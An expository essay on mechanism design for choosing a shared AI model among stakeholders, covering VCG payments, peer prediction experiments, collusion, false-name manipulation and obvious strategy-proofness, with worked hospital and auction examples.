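In this example, a fixed price solves the problem. If the provider charges the tester 8 for release, whatever the tester reports, a tester with a safe model gains 2 from release and a tester with an unsafe one loses 2. This works because the tester gets more from releasing a safe model. If releasing an unsafe model were worth 12 to the tester, perhaps because it would avoid months of repairs, no price would work, because a tester with an unsafe model would accept any price that a tester with a safe one would accept.

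Economists call assumptions that rule out such reversals single-crossing conditions. *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness* (Feng and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that efficient outcomes are possible if values meet a suitable single-crossing condition and a single number captures each participant's information.

### When information has several parts

A real safety evaluation produces more than one number. Suppose the tester learns how accurate a model is and how dangerous it is. Each point of accuracy adds 1 to the tester's payoff and 1 to the user's, while each point of danger subtracts 1 from the tester's payoff and 4 from the user's.

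| | Value to tester | Value to user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 3, danger 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy 8, danger 5 | 3 | −12 | −9 |

The provider should release the first model and withhold the second. But release is worth 3 to the tester in both cases, so no price for release can make the tester want the first model released but not the second.

Much of the research on this problem uses a guarantee called ex post incentive compatibility. It requires honesty to be optimal for each participant whatever the others know, as long as the others report honestly. This is weaker than requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy, which means it must be optimal even if the others lie.

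Even the weaker guarantee, ex post incentive compatibility, is usually out of reach when participants have multidimensional information and interdependent values. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that for generic valuations (all but exceptional ones), the only deterministic rules with this guarantee pick the same alternative whatever anyone reports. The result assumes that participants can pay each other in money that counts the same for everyone.

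The proof concerns the rates at which one piece of information offsets another. In the example, the tester needs one extra point of accuracy to offset a point of danger, while the user needs four. A rule that responds to the reports would require certain of these rates to be the same for all participants. That condition amounts to a system of differential equations that generic valuations don't satisfy.

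This result is worse than the one for participants with limited budgets, which still allowed a dictatorship at fixed prices. If the dictator's preferences depend on what the others know, the dictator will sometimes regret a choice made without listening to them, but listening gives them a reason to mislead the dictator.

The theorem doesn't cover lotteries, and private values are one of the exceptions that the word "generic" excludes. If only the tester has relevant information, a fixed price still gives a rule that responds to that information, though not an efficient one. The economist Bikhchandani replied in 2006 that ex post incentive compatibility is possible with multidimensional information if each participant cares only about what it receives. That result helps with the sale of private goods, but not with the hospitals' choice, because they all have to use the same assistant.

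In a setting with two participants and two alternatives, Hashimoto (2008) finds in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions* that the decision must still be almost constant, even without assuming quasi-linear utility.

A dominant strategy is even harder to achieve. Feng and Wu give an example of an auction with two bidders. Each receives a signal between 0 and 1, in steps of size $d$, and values the item at its own signal plus $\beta$ times the other bidder's signal. Suppose a bidder's chance of winning increases when its signal rises from $s - d$ to $s$, and consider the price per unit of that added probability.

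- A bidder with signal $s$ must be willing to pay it even if the other's true signal is 0, so the price can't exceed $s$.
- A bidder with signal $s - d$ must be unwilling to pay it even if the other's true signal is 1, so the price can't be less than $s - d + \beta$.

Both conditions can hold only if $\beta \le d$. If signals can take any value between 0 and 1, the steps are infinitely small, so with any interdependence the auction must ignore each bidder's own report when it sets that bidder's chance of winning. Designers of alignment mechanisms want dominant strategies so that stakeholders needn't rely on each other's honesty, but they will rarely get them with shared information.

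A provider may do better by making sure that no single stakeholder knows much that the others don't. McLean and Postlewaite showed that a modified VCG mechanism with small extra payments restores the incentive to be honest if each participant is "informationally small", which roughly means that their information adds little to what the others know together. If five testers examine the same model and four of them report the same fault, the fifth can hardly change anyone's estimate of the model's safety. Hiring several independent testers would therefore reduce each one's power to mislead, unless they coordinate their reports.

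### Paying after the results are in

Claudio Mezzetti addressed the problem in 2004 by delaying the payments. Participants first report what they know, and the provider chooses an outcome. After experiencing the outcome, participants report how much it was worth to them. Each participant then receives the total value that the others report in this second round, or pays it if the total is negative.

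A tester that lies about an unsafe model now gains 6 from its release but must pay the user's loss of 20, so it ends up with −14 instead of 0. If the model is safe, an honest tester gets its own 10 plus another 10 from the provider. The tester's net gain always equals the total value of the outcome, so it wants what is best for both. The provider can recover some of the money by charging a fee that doesn't depend on the tester's reports, as long as the tester will still take part.

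The user's second report affects only the tester's payment, so the user has no reason to lie, but also no reason to measure its losses carefully. If the provider passed the tester's 20 on to the user as compensation, the user would gain by exaggerating the harm. The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that everyone will want to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives a buyer-seller example in which this kind of mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees voluntary trade.

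Data from deployment could replace the user's second report. The traffic reports that Hao and Duan study are a favourable case, because a navigation service can later check them against delayed data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. Their mechanism charges nobody, but payments could be based on the same data. They point out that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks can't be checked this way.

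Only some of the harm a hospital assistant causes can be verified later. Hospital records might show that a wrong dose injured a patient, and an auditor might trace the dose to the assistant's advice. For payments to work, the harm would have to come to light before the tester's payment is due, and the tester would have to be able to afford it. Rare injuries make this harder, because the tester might owe nothing for several years and then owe more than it has. Some harms leave no record, as when a patient trusts a reassuring answer and never comes in. No later measurement can settle whether a reply was too cautious for a particular community's taste.

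### Paying for agreement

When nobody can check the answers, a provider can use peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. It pays each participant according to how their report compares with other people's. Like the bets on other stakeholders' types, it relies on correlation. If what I saw makes it more likely that you saw the same thing, a suitable payment for agreement makes it best for me to report honestly, as long as you do too.

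In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a later version of the method in 2014, using a story about Halloween. Children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20 percent of the sweets at the first type and 70 percent at the second, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet at random, and a clown pays each child according to what all the children claim to have received. In one version, the payments in dollars were as follows.

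| | Another player claims M&M's | Another player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| You claim M&M's | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| You claim gummy bears | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A player who receives M&M's should conclude that the house is probably of the second type and that another player has M&M's with probability 0.59. If the others are honest, this player earns 0.92 on average by claiming M&M's and 0.67 by claiming gummy bears. A player with gummy bears earns 0.90 on average by being honest and 0.57 by lying. If the two types of house gave out sweets in the same proportions, players could infer nothing about each other's sweets from their own, and no payments of this kind could make honesty strictly better for both kinds of player.

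Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone claiming M&M's regardless of what they received. Each player then earns 1.50, compared with an average of 0.91 under honesty, so the provider pays the most for uninformative reports. Equilibria like this exist under any such payment rule because it compares reports only with each other. With at least four players, the designer can make universal agreement unprofitable, but other uninformative patterns may remain.

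### What players did

In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the players were 1,988 workers in the United States recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players couldn't communicate, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from their sweets and claims with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating unobserved states that change over time.

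| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended in an uninformative pattern | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% all claimed M&M's | About 5% or fewer |
| Agreement on either sweet pays the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% all claimed gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Universal agreement is not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% split three to one | None |
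| Universal agreement pays very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% all claimed M&M's | None |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer either sweet, but they settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Some said in an exit survey that they had done this deliberately. The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on a single claim but didn't make them honest. Under the third, more than half the players used a strategy close to claiming a sweet at random.

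Another 411 people played alone for a flat 0.90 a round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when telling the truth is as easy as playing strategically. The peer prediction payments may have prompted people to look for a strategy that paid more than telling the truth.

The comparison is suggestive, but the solo players also had no group to coordinate with and saw nobody else's claims, so the payments may not explain the whole difference. Every player was also told in the instructions that either claim was acceptable. Gao and colleagues note that fixed groups playing many rounds may behave differently from people who meet once. They also suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when honesty takes effort, as it does for an annotator who has to read two long medical answers before choosing the better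 one. The players only had to look at a sweet.

A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, has had somewhat more encouraging results. In a 2012 survey that Gao and colleagues describe, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used it than when it didn't. But Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms meant to reward truth-telling and found the evidence for their effects on honesty "limited and generally weak". Most of these mechanisms are so complex that researchers can't easily explain them to participants.

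Peer prediction fits questions of fact better than questions of taste. Suppose an annotator prefers cautious answers but believes that 70 percent of the others prefer permissive ones. If matching another annotator's report pays 1.50 and a mismatch pays 0.10, the annotator expects to earn 0.52 by reporting honestly and 1.08 by claiming to prefer permissive answers. Paying more for agreement on the rarer opinion can fix this only if annotators with different tastes also have different expectations about the others. If they all expect the same 70 percent, no payment for agreement can make both groups strictly prefer to report truthfully.

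The payments must also outweigh whatever a stakeholder gains by changing the model. Players in the Halloween game didn't care what the clown did with their answers, but without VCG payments, East gains $15,000 by understating the value of Balanced. Under the first rule in the experiment, a player with M&M's loses only about 0.25 on average by lying. If the hospitals' reports were no more closely correlated than the sweets, the provider would have to multiply every payment by about 59,000 to keep East honest, and its largest payment to a single hospital would be about $88,000.

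## Coordinated reports and false identities

VCG guarantees that a hospital can't gain by lying on its own, but two hospitals may gain by lying together. Hospitals with similar patients and preferences have a reason to try this.

Suppose East and South each report that Permissive, their favourite, is worth 150 and leave the rest of their reports unchanged. Permissive wins with a total of 300. If either hospital dropped out, the other's report of 150 would still be enough for Permissive to win. Neither is pivotal, and so neither pays.

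| | Net benefit if all are honest | Net benefit after the joint lie |
|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 |
| East | 35 | 50 |
| South | 30 | 45 |
| Provider (payments received) | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 95 |

East and South gain 15 each. The provider loses the most, because it no longer collects North's payment.

The lie works because each partner's report lowers the other's menu price. East's price for Permissive is 70 minus whatever South reports for it, so it falls from 25 to zero once South reports 70 or more. A small lie can backfire. If each hospital adds only 6 to its true value, Permissive wins by 107 to 105, but each owes 19 and ends up 4 worse off than if both had been honest.

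### Registering twice

East can do this without South's help by entering as two hospitals that each report 150 for Permissive. South reports honestly, Permissive wins, and East again pays nothing. Much smaller claims also work. If each of East's two names reports 26 for Permissive and nothing for the other versions, Permissive wins by 97 to 70. It would still win by 71 to 70 if either one of the names were removed, so neither pays anything. The two claims add up to 52, barely more than the 50 that Permissive is worth to East. If East reported 52 under a single name, it would pay 25.

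North can even avoid its bill of 30 without misstating its total values. It splits them equally among four names, reporting 15 for Cautious, 10 for Balanced and nothing for Permissive under each. Balanced still wins with 105. Without any one of the names, Balanced and Permissive would tie at 95, so North owes nothing under any name. A hospital with four departments could do this using real people.

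The RLHF game has the same weakness. Its payments deter a group from overstating its size, but Sun and colleagues take the list of groups as given. In the earlier case of two one-member groups and two responses, the first group gets a net benefit of 0.66 from reporting honestly. If it claims 20 members, the trained model gives its favourite response almost every time, but the group owes 1.04 for a model worth 1.00 to it. If it instead registers as two groups of ten, it gets the same model and pays a total of about 0.01.

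Splitting a group into smaller groups with the same preferences never raises its total bill under any of the training penalties in the RLHF game, because the best achievable value of the objective is a convex function of the reports. If a group splits in two, each half pays only for the difference it makes when the other half is already present, and by then the model has little further to move. The game's public upper limit on group size doesn't prevent this, since a group can stay below it by registering more times.

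### Impossibility results

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that for a yes-or-no decision about a public project, no choice of payments can prevent groups from manipulating a mechanism while keeping it efficient and truthful for individuals. In this setting, any efficient mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy must be a Groves mechanism, the family that includes VCG. If the project goes ahead, each participant receives the sum of the others' reported values plus an amount that doesn't depend on their own report. Otherwise, they receive only that second amount.

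The argument is short for a coalition of two. Let the partners report $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $O$ be the total that everyone else reports. If the project goes ahead, the partners together receive

$$(w_2 + O + h_1) + (w_1 + O + h_2)$$

where $h_1$ may depend on $w_2$ but not on $w_1$, and $h_2$ the reverse. To give the pair no reason to lie, this joint sum must not change with their reports as long as the decision stays the same. If the project is rejected, they receive $h_1 + h_2$, so both terms must be constant in the partners' reports. But then, if the project goes ahead, every extra dollar that either partner claims brings the pair another dollar.

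Green and Laffont extend the result to coalitions of any fixed size, so a designer can't rule out manipulation even by groups of exactly five, for example. A provider that knew who was colluding could treat them as a single participant, but colluders have no reason to admit it. East and South would owe 20 for Balanced as one participant, but they owe nothing separately.

Large populations are safer from collusion. Green and Laffont show that if people's values are independent and normally distributed, the chance that any small coalition can gain more than a given amount per member approaches zero as the population grows. In their conclusion, they define small as below the sixth root of the population, or ten people in a population of one million, but in their introduction they give the square root. They expect larger coalitions to suffer from free-riding and high enforcement costs, and to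 be easy to recognise or infiltrate. These arguments don't protect a group of three hospitals, where any two are a majority.

*The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) proves the main result on false identities, which is that no combinatorial auction can be both efficient and proof against false names. In these auctions, people bid on packages of different items. In one example, a bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival will pay 12 for the pair but nothing for one alone. Under VCG, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If it bids for each item under a different name, it still wins both but pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

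VCG itself is safe from false names if the presence of more bidders never increases what an extra bidder adds to the best achievable total. This holds, for instance, when bidders compete for identical units and each further unit is worth no more to them than the last. The condition fails for the choice of a shared assistant because a supporter of one version can add more when another supporter of that version is already present. East's first name, with its claim of 26, raises the best total from 70 to 71, and the second raises it from 71 to 97. The second increase exceeds the first by 25, which is the amount East saves by splitting.

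Even where VCG resists false names, it may not resist collusion. Yokoo and colleagues describe two bidders who would each win a different item and pay 8 for it. If each pretends to want only the item it would win, both pay nothing.

### An experiment with and without chat

A profitable joint lie matters only if people find it and trust each other to carry it out. Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited*, tested whether people do this at the University of Innsbruck with 80 participants in groups of five. Each group made a separate decision on each of four proposals, using VCG payments. Three members formed a majority with identical values and two formed a minority.

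| Value of proposal | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To each majority member | 30 | −20 | −30 | 10 |
| To each minority member | 10 | 40 | −20 | −40 |
| To the whole group | 110 | 20 | −130 | −50 |

Honest reports would have selected Alpha and Beta, for a total value of 130. The majority preferred Alpha and Delta, worth only 60. Reports could range from −60 to 60, and if all three majority members reported −60 for Beta and 60 for Delta, they were certain to block Beta and get Delta without paying anything. Everyone knew everyone else's values and had tables showing what each report would earn. Groups played ten rounds. In half of them, members of the same side could chat anonymously for five minutes, but their agreements were not binding.

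| Share of group decisions | First three rounds | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No chat: Alpha and Beta | 25% | 54% |
| No chat: Alpha and Delta | 33% | 21% |
| Chat: Alpha and Beta | 17% | 0% |
| Chat: Alpha and Delta | 63% | 92% |

Without chat, only about a tenth of the majority's reports on Beta and Delta were at the useful extreme, and experience didn't significantly change this. With chat, 72 percent of their reports on Beta and 86 percent of those on Delta were extreme by the last three rounds. Chat seems to have helped people understand the strategy as well as coordinate, because in the logs some players grasped it only after a partner explained it. In three of the eight majorities, members mentioned that the strategy was unfair to the minority, but their partners soon dropped the subject.

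The published version of the study, by Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2013), reaches the same conclusion. The experiment was small, and it made collusion easy because the majority's members wanted exactly the same things and knew everyone's values. East and South would have to estimate North's values, but they would also have longer to talk than the five minutes allowed in the experiment.

### Possible defences

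The provider can easily check identities when the stakeholders are three licensed hospitals, but it still has to decide whether departments, subsidiaries and members of a hospital chain count separately. North's four departments show how much money can depend on that decision. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, warns that an auctioneer is exposed to false names unless it completely controls the bidders' identities and the contracts between them. If the provider collects preferences from the public online, a new email address may be enough to create a new identity. Stricter checks would help, but would also turn away people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as patients.

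Limiting the size of each report does not reliably prevent coordinated manipulation. Suppose no hospital may claim more than 60 for any version. East and South can each report 60 for Permissive and zero for the other two. Permissive then beats Cautious by 120 to 60. If either hospital were removed, the two versions would tie, so neither hospital pays. The majority in Innsbruck also succeeded within a limit of 60. A lower limit would mainly hurt an honest hospital with unusually strong needs, because a dishonest one could get around it by reporting under more names.

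Keeping preferences secret makes a joint lie riskier. If Cautious were worth 200 to North instead of 60, East and South's claims of 150 would still win them Permissive, but East would owe 60 and South 50, which is more than Permissive is worth to either of them. Secrecy also seems to discourage people who act alone from manipulating. In a voting experiment reported in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe found surprisingly little manipulation, even by people who knew the other voters' preferences. It rose significantly when they also knew how the others had voted. But the players in Innsbruck never saw anyone else's individual reports, and those who could chat didn't need to see them in order to manipulate.

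Secrecy also makes it easier for the provider to cheat. It could invent a fourth hospital that values Permissive at 9 and the other versions at zero. Balanced would still win, by 105 to 104, but North's bill would rise from 30 to 39. Sellers use similar tricks in online auctions. Fake bidders made up nearly 10 percent of all bidders on eBay Motors, according to one estimate from 2020. An independent auditor could check that every participant exists, but Rothkopf points out that a seller can also ask a real ally to submit an insincere bid.

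Distrust between partners protects the hospitals better than it protects an ordinary auction. In Rothkopf's example, one bidder values an item at 100 and bribes a rival who values it at 90 to stay out. In a second-price auction, the first bidder can safely bid 100 and still expect to pay very little. If the rival breaks the deal and bids 90, it loses both the item and the bribe. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid low to benefit from the deal, and the rival could easily outbid it.

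East has no such protection. If it claims 150 for Permissive and South reports the truth, Permissive still wins and South still pays nothing, but East owes 25 and ends up with 25 instead of the 35 it would have got by reporting honestly. South gives up nothing by backing out, and avoids the risk of a large bill if North's values turn out to be higher than expected. But non-binding agreements held in Innsbruck, and hospitals that work together every year have more reason than students to keep their agreements. A hospital can also avoid relying on a partner by registering twice.

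When there are many potential participants, the provider could ask only a random sample. Green and Laffont suggested this earlier as a way to make collusion difficult and unlikely, since most of the people a coalition recruits would never be asked. But the provider would learn less about what people want, and a few colluders who happened to be chosen together would have more influence in a small sample.

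### Why VCG is rare in practice

In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom give four weaknesses of VCG to explain why sellers rarely use it for several items. Two are its vulnerability to collusion and to bidding under false names. The other two concern revenue, which can be very low and can fall when more people take part or bid more. In their example, one bidder will pay $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences and nothing for a single one. If a second bidder will pay $2 billion for either licence, the seller earns $2 billion. If a third bidder with the same values as the second joins, the second and third bidders each win a licence and pay nothing.

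The hospitals' provider could lose revenue in the same way. If a fourth hospital joined and valued Balanced at 30 and the other versions at zero, North would no longer be pivotal and the provider's revenue would fall from 30 to zero. VCG payments do not depend on the cost of training a model, so the provider would need another source of money, such as a fixed membership fee, which some hospitals might refuse to pay.

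Rothkopf adds objections that apply even when everyone is honest and the mechanism earns enough. An honest report reveals how much a participant values an outcome, and others can exploit that. He imagines a builder who truthfully bids $100 million for a contract, wins, and is paid the next-best bid of $150 million. The builder must then negotiate with unions and banks that know there is $50 million to spare. Similarly, a hospital that reports how much it values an assistant gives the provider information to use in the next price negotiation.

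Truthfulness can also fail across a series of decisions. Rothkopf cites a concrete mixer who needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and can bid in a second-price auction on Monday or another on Tuesday. The right bid on Monday depends on how much competition the mixer expects on Tuesday. Hospitals face a similar problem if they can wait for next year's model or a rival provider's.

As far as Rothkopf knew in 2007, nobody had used the general VCG process in real commerce, but by 2014 Facebook was using it to sell advertising. Rothkopf declined to say which of his objections mattered most, because that depends on the setting. If a few hospitals share one assistant, private agreements are probably the greater danger, because the provider can check three licences more easily than it can stop two hospitals from talking to each other. If the provider takes reports from thousands of online accounts,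 false names are the more serious threat, because one person can create them without persuading anyone else.

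## Bounded rationality: why a dominant strategy can go unseen

Under VCG, East does best by reporting honestly, whether or not East knows it. But *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee that participants "recognize, trust, or follow" the truthful strategy.

East never sees its menu of prices, so it has to compare telling the truth with each possible lie for every combination of reports North and South might make.

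### A sealed bid and a rising clock

Even the simplest strategy-proof auction requires this kind of reasoning. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) gives the example of a bidder in a sealed second-price auction who values an object at $40 and is tempted to bid $50.

| Highest rival bid | Result of bidding 40 | Result of bidding 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Wins and gains 10 | Wins and gains 10 |
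| 45 | Loses the object, gains 0 | Wins and is 5 worse off |
| 60 | Loses the object, gains 0 | Loses the object, gains 0 |

The higher bid never helps. But a bidder who doesn't separate the cases may notice only that a higher bid wins more often and that the winner usually pays less than they bid. Both observations are true and seem to favour bidding more.

Now suppose the price starts low and rises, and each bidder decides when to quit. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the last rival quit. Choosing when to quit is equivalent to choosing a sealed bid, so in theory the two auctions have the same result. But the bidder's decision is much easier. At a price of 30, quitting gives zero, while staying until 40 gives zero or more. The bidder doesn't have to think about what the others might do. In laboratory experiments, people play the dominant strategy far more often in the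 rising-price auction than in the sealed-bid one.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a definition. A strategy $S$ is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant could first depart from it to some other strategy $S'$,

$$\text{best possible result of } S' \;\le\; \text{worst possible result of } S$$

Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same behaviour by the others. Obvious dominance compares the worst case for the dominant strategy with the best case for the alternative, even if those cases could never occur together. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if the truthful strategy is obviously dominant for everyone.

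Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person with a particular limitation can recognise as dominant. This person knows which results each of their choices could lead to, but can't compare those results case by case, holding the others' behaviour fixed. To such a person, a second-price auction looks just like a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins and pays no more than their bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in a third-price auction, it can be profitable to bid more than the object is worth.

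Obvious dominance is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that if White has a winning strategy in chess, that strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win. But such a strategy is hard to find. An easy choice, meanwhile, may not meet the definition. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is plainly best, but it isn't obviously dominant, because its worst result is 10, while picking 9 could bring 209.

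### East's form

Under VCG, honesty is dominant for East but fails the test for obvious dominance. If East reports honestly, North and South may want Cautious so much that it wins anyway, and East gains nothing. If East lies about the value of Balanced, North and South may both want Permissive, and East gets it at no charge, a gain of 50.

The comparison makes honesty look worse than it is, because if North and South both wanted Permissive, an honest East would also have got it for free. But to see that, East has to compare honesty with lying separately for each combination of what North and South want.

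Asking the hospitals questions one at a time wouldn't solve the problem. Li proves that in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, no group can lie together in a way that leaves every member better off. If a group could, the first member to lie would get a better result than one it might have got by being honest, so honesty would not be obviously dominant. East and South can each gain 15 if both exaggerate the value of Permissive, so no obviously strategy-proof sequence of questions can reproduce VCG's choices and payments.

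A clock does work for two hospitals and two versions. Suppose only North and East choose between Balanced, which North prefers by 40, and Permissive, which East prefers by 15. The price rises until East quits at 15, and North gets Balanced for 15, its VCG payment. If South joins, East can't settle the choice by quitting, because South may still outweigh North. Li shows that for a yes-or-no decision about a shared good, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism must let the first participant with a real choice settle the decision alone. A rule that maximises total value can't give this power to a hospital that the other two might outweigh.

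### Which rules pass

Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, looked for obviously strategy-proof rules in several settings and found few. Even a majority vote between two options fails the standard, because the first voter could vote honestly and lose, or vote dishonestly and still get the option they wanted if everyone else votes for it. Most people can probably see that lying is pointless here, so the standard seems too strict in this case.

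With more options, the analysis covers preferences that fit a left-right scale. Each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The hospitals' preferences fit this pattern if the options are ordered Cautious, Balanced, Permissive. The best-known strategy-proof rule for such preferences picks the median favourite, which here is Permissive. With three or more voters, this rule fails for the same reason as majority voting.

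Bade and Gonczarowski prove that when the options are whole numbers on a scale, the only obviously strategy-proof rules that always pick an option if it is everyone's favourite are "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". Under such a rule, one participant can choose freely from a central range but needs the consent of certain others to move beyond it, and more extreme options may require more people's consent.

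Suppose North is the dictator and can choose Balanced freely, but needs East's consent for Cautious. North asks to move towards Cautious, and the provider asks East whether to stop at Balanced. East says yes, because going further could only lead to something it likes less. North risked nothing by asking, since the worst it could get was Balanced, which it could have chosen anyway.

The theorem also allows a separate procedure for choosing between two neighbouring options, but this exception disappears if the rule has to work on ever finer scales. One special case is to pick the most cautious of the hospitals' favourite options. The provider starts at the cautious end and moves along until a hospital says stop. A provider that considers too much caution safer than too little might accept this rule, but it ignores how many hospitals disagree and how strongly.

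Payments don't help much. Bade and Gonczarowski also prove that no auction of two or more goods passes the test if it always maximises total value and charges losers nothing, even if a bidder's value for a bundle is just the sum of the values of its parts. In their example, a clock auction for a bottle of wine is followed by another for a violin, and one person bids in both. Each auction would pass on its own, but the two together fail. While the price of the wine is still below its value to her, she might win neither good if she stays in, but might later get the violin for nothing if she drops out.

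The theorem covers goods that go to individual bidders, so it doesn't apply directly to a shared assistant. But it shows how quickly obvious strategy-proofness becomes unattainable as decisions get more complicated.

### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

A stakeholder that can't work out its best report might still learn it from experience, but VCG gives little feedback. If North and South are honest, East can report any value from 0 to just under 60 for Permissive, and Balanced still wins and East still pays nothing. Permissive wins only if East reports more than 60, which leaves East 10 worse off.

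An exaggeration matters only if it tips the decision, and a small one can tip only a close decision. If Permissive would have lost by $m$, a lie that makes it win costs East exactly $m$. Suppose that East exaggerates by $d$, and that Permissive's margin of victory or defeat is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100. The lie tips the decision with probability $d/100$ and then costs $d/2$ on average, so the expected cost is

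$$\frac{d}{100}\cdot\frac{d}{2} = \frac{d^2}{200}$$

Exaggerating by $5,000 costs East an average of $125, and exaggerating by $20,000 costs it an average of $2,000. The penalty rises with the square of the exaggeration, so it is very small near the truth.

This makes learning slow. A hospital that exaggerates will usually get the same version and the same bill as if it had been honest, so it sees no sign of a mistake. If its favourite wins at a low price, it may even think the exaggeration helped. It would need many similar decisions to notice the occasional loss, but hospitals may choose a shared assistant only once every several years.

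East's harmless mistakes can still hurt others, since overstating the value of Permissive raises North's bill for Balanced.

### Untruthful equilibria

Weak penalties also allow untruthful reports to persist. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Under VCG, honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, but there are others. Suppose North claims that Cautious is worth 200 and the other versions nothing, while East and South report zero for everything. Cautious, North's favourite, wins, and North pays nothing. East would have to pay 200 to get Permissive instead, so it has no reason to change its report, and neither does South. The total value is 70 instead of 105, but no hospital can gain by switching to a truthful report.

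This equilibrium requires only that East and South expect North to insist on Cautious, not that anyone agree in secret. East and South would do equally well by being honest or staying silent.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a stricter standard that rules out such cases. A mechanism securely implements a rule if participants have dominant strategies that produce the right outcome and every Nash equilibrium produces it too. They prove that this is possible exactly when the rule is strategy-proof and has what they call the rectangular property. This property covers any set of lies in which each participant, given the others' lies, would do equally well by telling the truth. It requires these lies to produce the same outcome as if everyone were honest. Otherwise, the lies would be an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

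One consequence is that anyone who changes the outcome, including other people's payments, must also change their own utility. This condition fails when East raises North's bill without affecting its own utility. According to Saijo and colleagues, no rule that maximises total value can be securely implemented in the standard setting with payments if the options are discrete, as the three versions are.

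Smooth decisions can meet the standard, such as choosing how much of a public good to provide when any amount is possible and any change in a report changes the amount. *Secure Implementation Experiments (2006)* found clear differences in truthful play between a strategy-proof mechanism with many equilibria and one with a single equilibrium.

The RLHF game is smooth in this sense if the provider uses the KL penalty and can train any model exactly. Each group's menu then has a single best model. A group can get that model only by reporting truthfully or by making a report that has the same effect on training, so every equilibrium produces the same model as honest reporting. This advantage disappears if the provider chooses from a short list of hybrids. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, which used such a list, a group could claim one and a half times its true size without changing the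 result.

Even with exact training, the penalty for a small lie is tiny. In the example with two groups and two responses, if the first group says that response B is worth 0.3 to it instead of 0.4, its net benefit falls by about 0.001, or 0.2 percent.

### What the approximate guarantee covers

When the reward scores are noisy, honesty is only approximately optimal in the RLHF game. The most a group can gain by misreporting its preferences is $2 w_i \epsilon$, where $w_i$ is its size and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in a score. Sun and colleagues argue that groups will tend to be honest if this gain is too small to justify the work of finding the best lie and changing the reward model to match.

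The bound limits how much a group can gain by lying, so it is useful against a group that calculates well and looks for an advantage. It is much less useful against groups that misunderstand the mechanism, because it doesn't limit how far their reports may be from the truth. A group that wrongly believes it will benefit from exaggerating will exaggerate even if this makes it worse off. It also doesn't need an extensive search to find a lie, since overstating what it wants may be the first idea that occurs to it.

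Two reports can also give a group nearly the same benefit but produce quite different models. In the two-group example, if the first group claims that B is worth 0, its net benefit falls by about 0.02 and the share of response A rises from 50 to about 60 percent. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound for a one-member group is also 0.02. A group that ignores differences of this size has no strong reason to prefer the honest report, but the other group would notice the change in the model.

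### Why people might misreport

The most natural explanation for lies in a strategy-proof mechanism is that people fail to reason through the cases. In a second-price auction, this could explain why people bid too much. They see that a higher bid is more likely to win, but not that the extra wins are unprofitable.

Zhang suggests that people may find the dominant strategy by comparing neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are in whole dollars, ties mean no sale, and someone values an object at $3.50. Bids of $4 and $5 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4, and then the $5 bid wins at a loss. By moving one step at a time, the bidder can reach the best bid without comparing distant bids across many cases. If people reason this way, a clock auction may help because bidders consider one small step at a time, and not only because it makes the worst case of honesty good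 enough.

Some lies may be deliberate. In *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) consider people who judge a result against what they expected and feel disappointments more strongly than pleasant surprises. Such people may prefer to lie, giving up a small chance of a good outcome to avoid disappointment.

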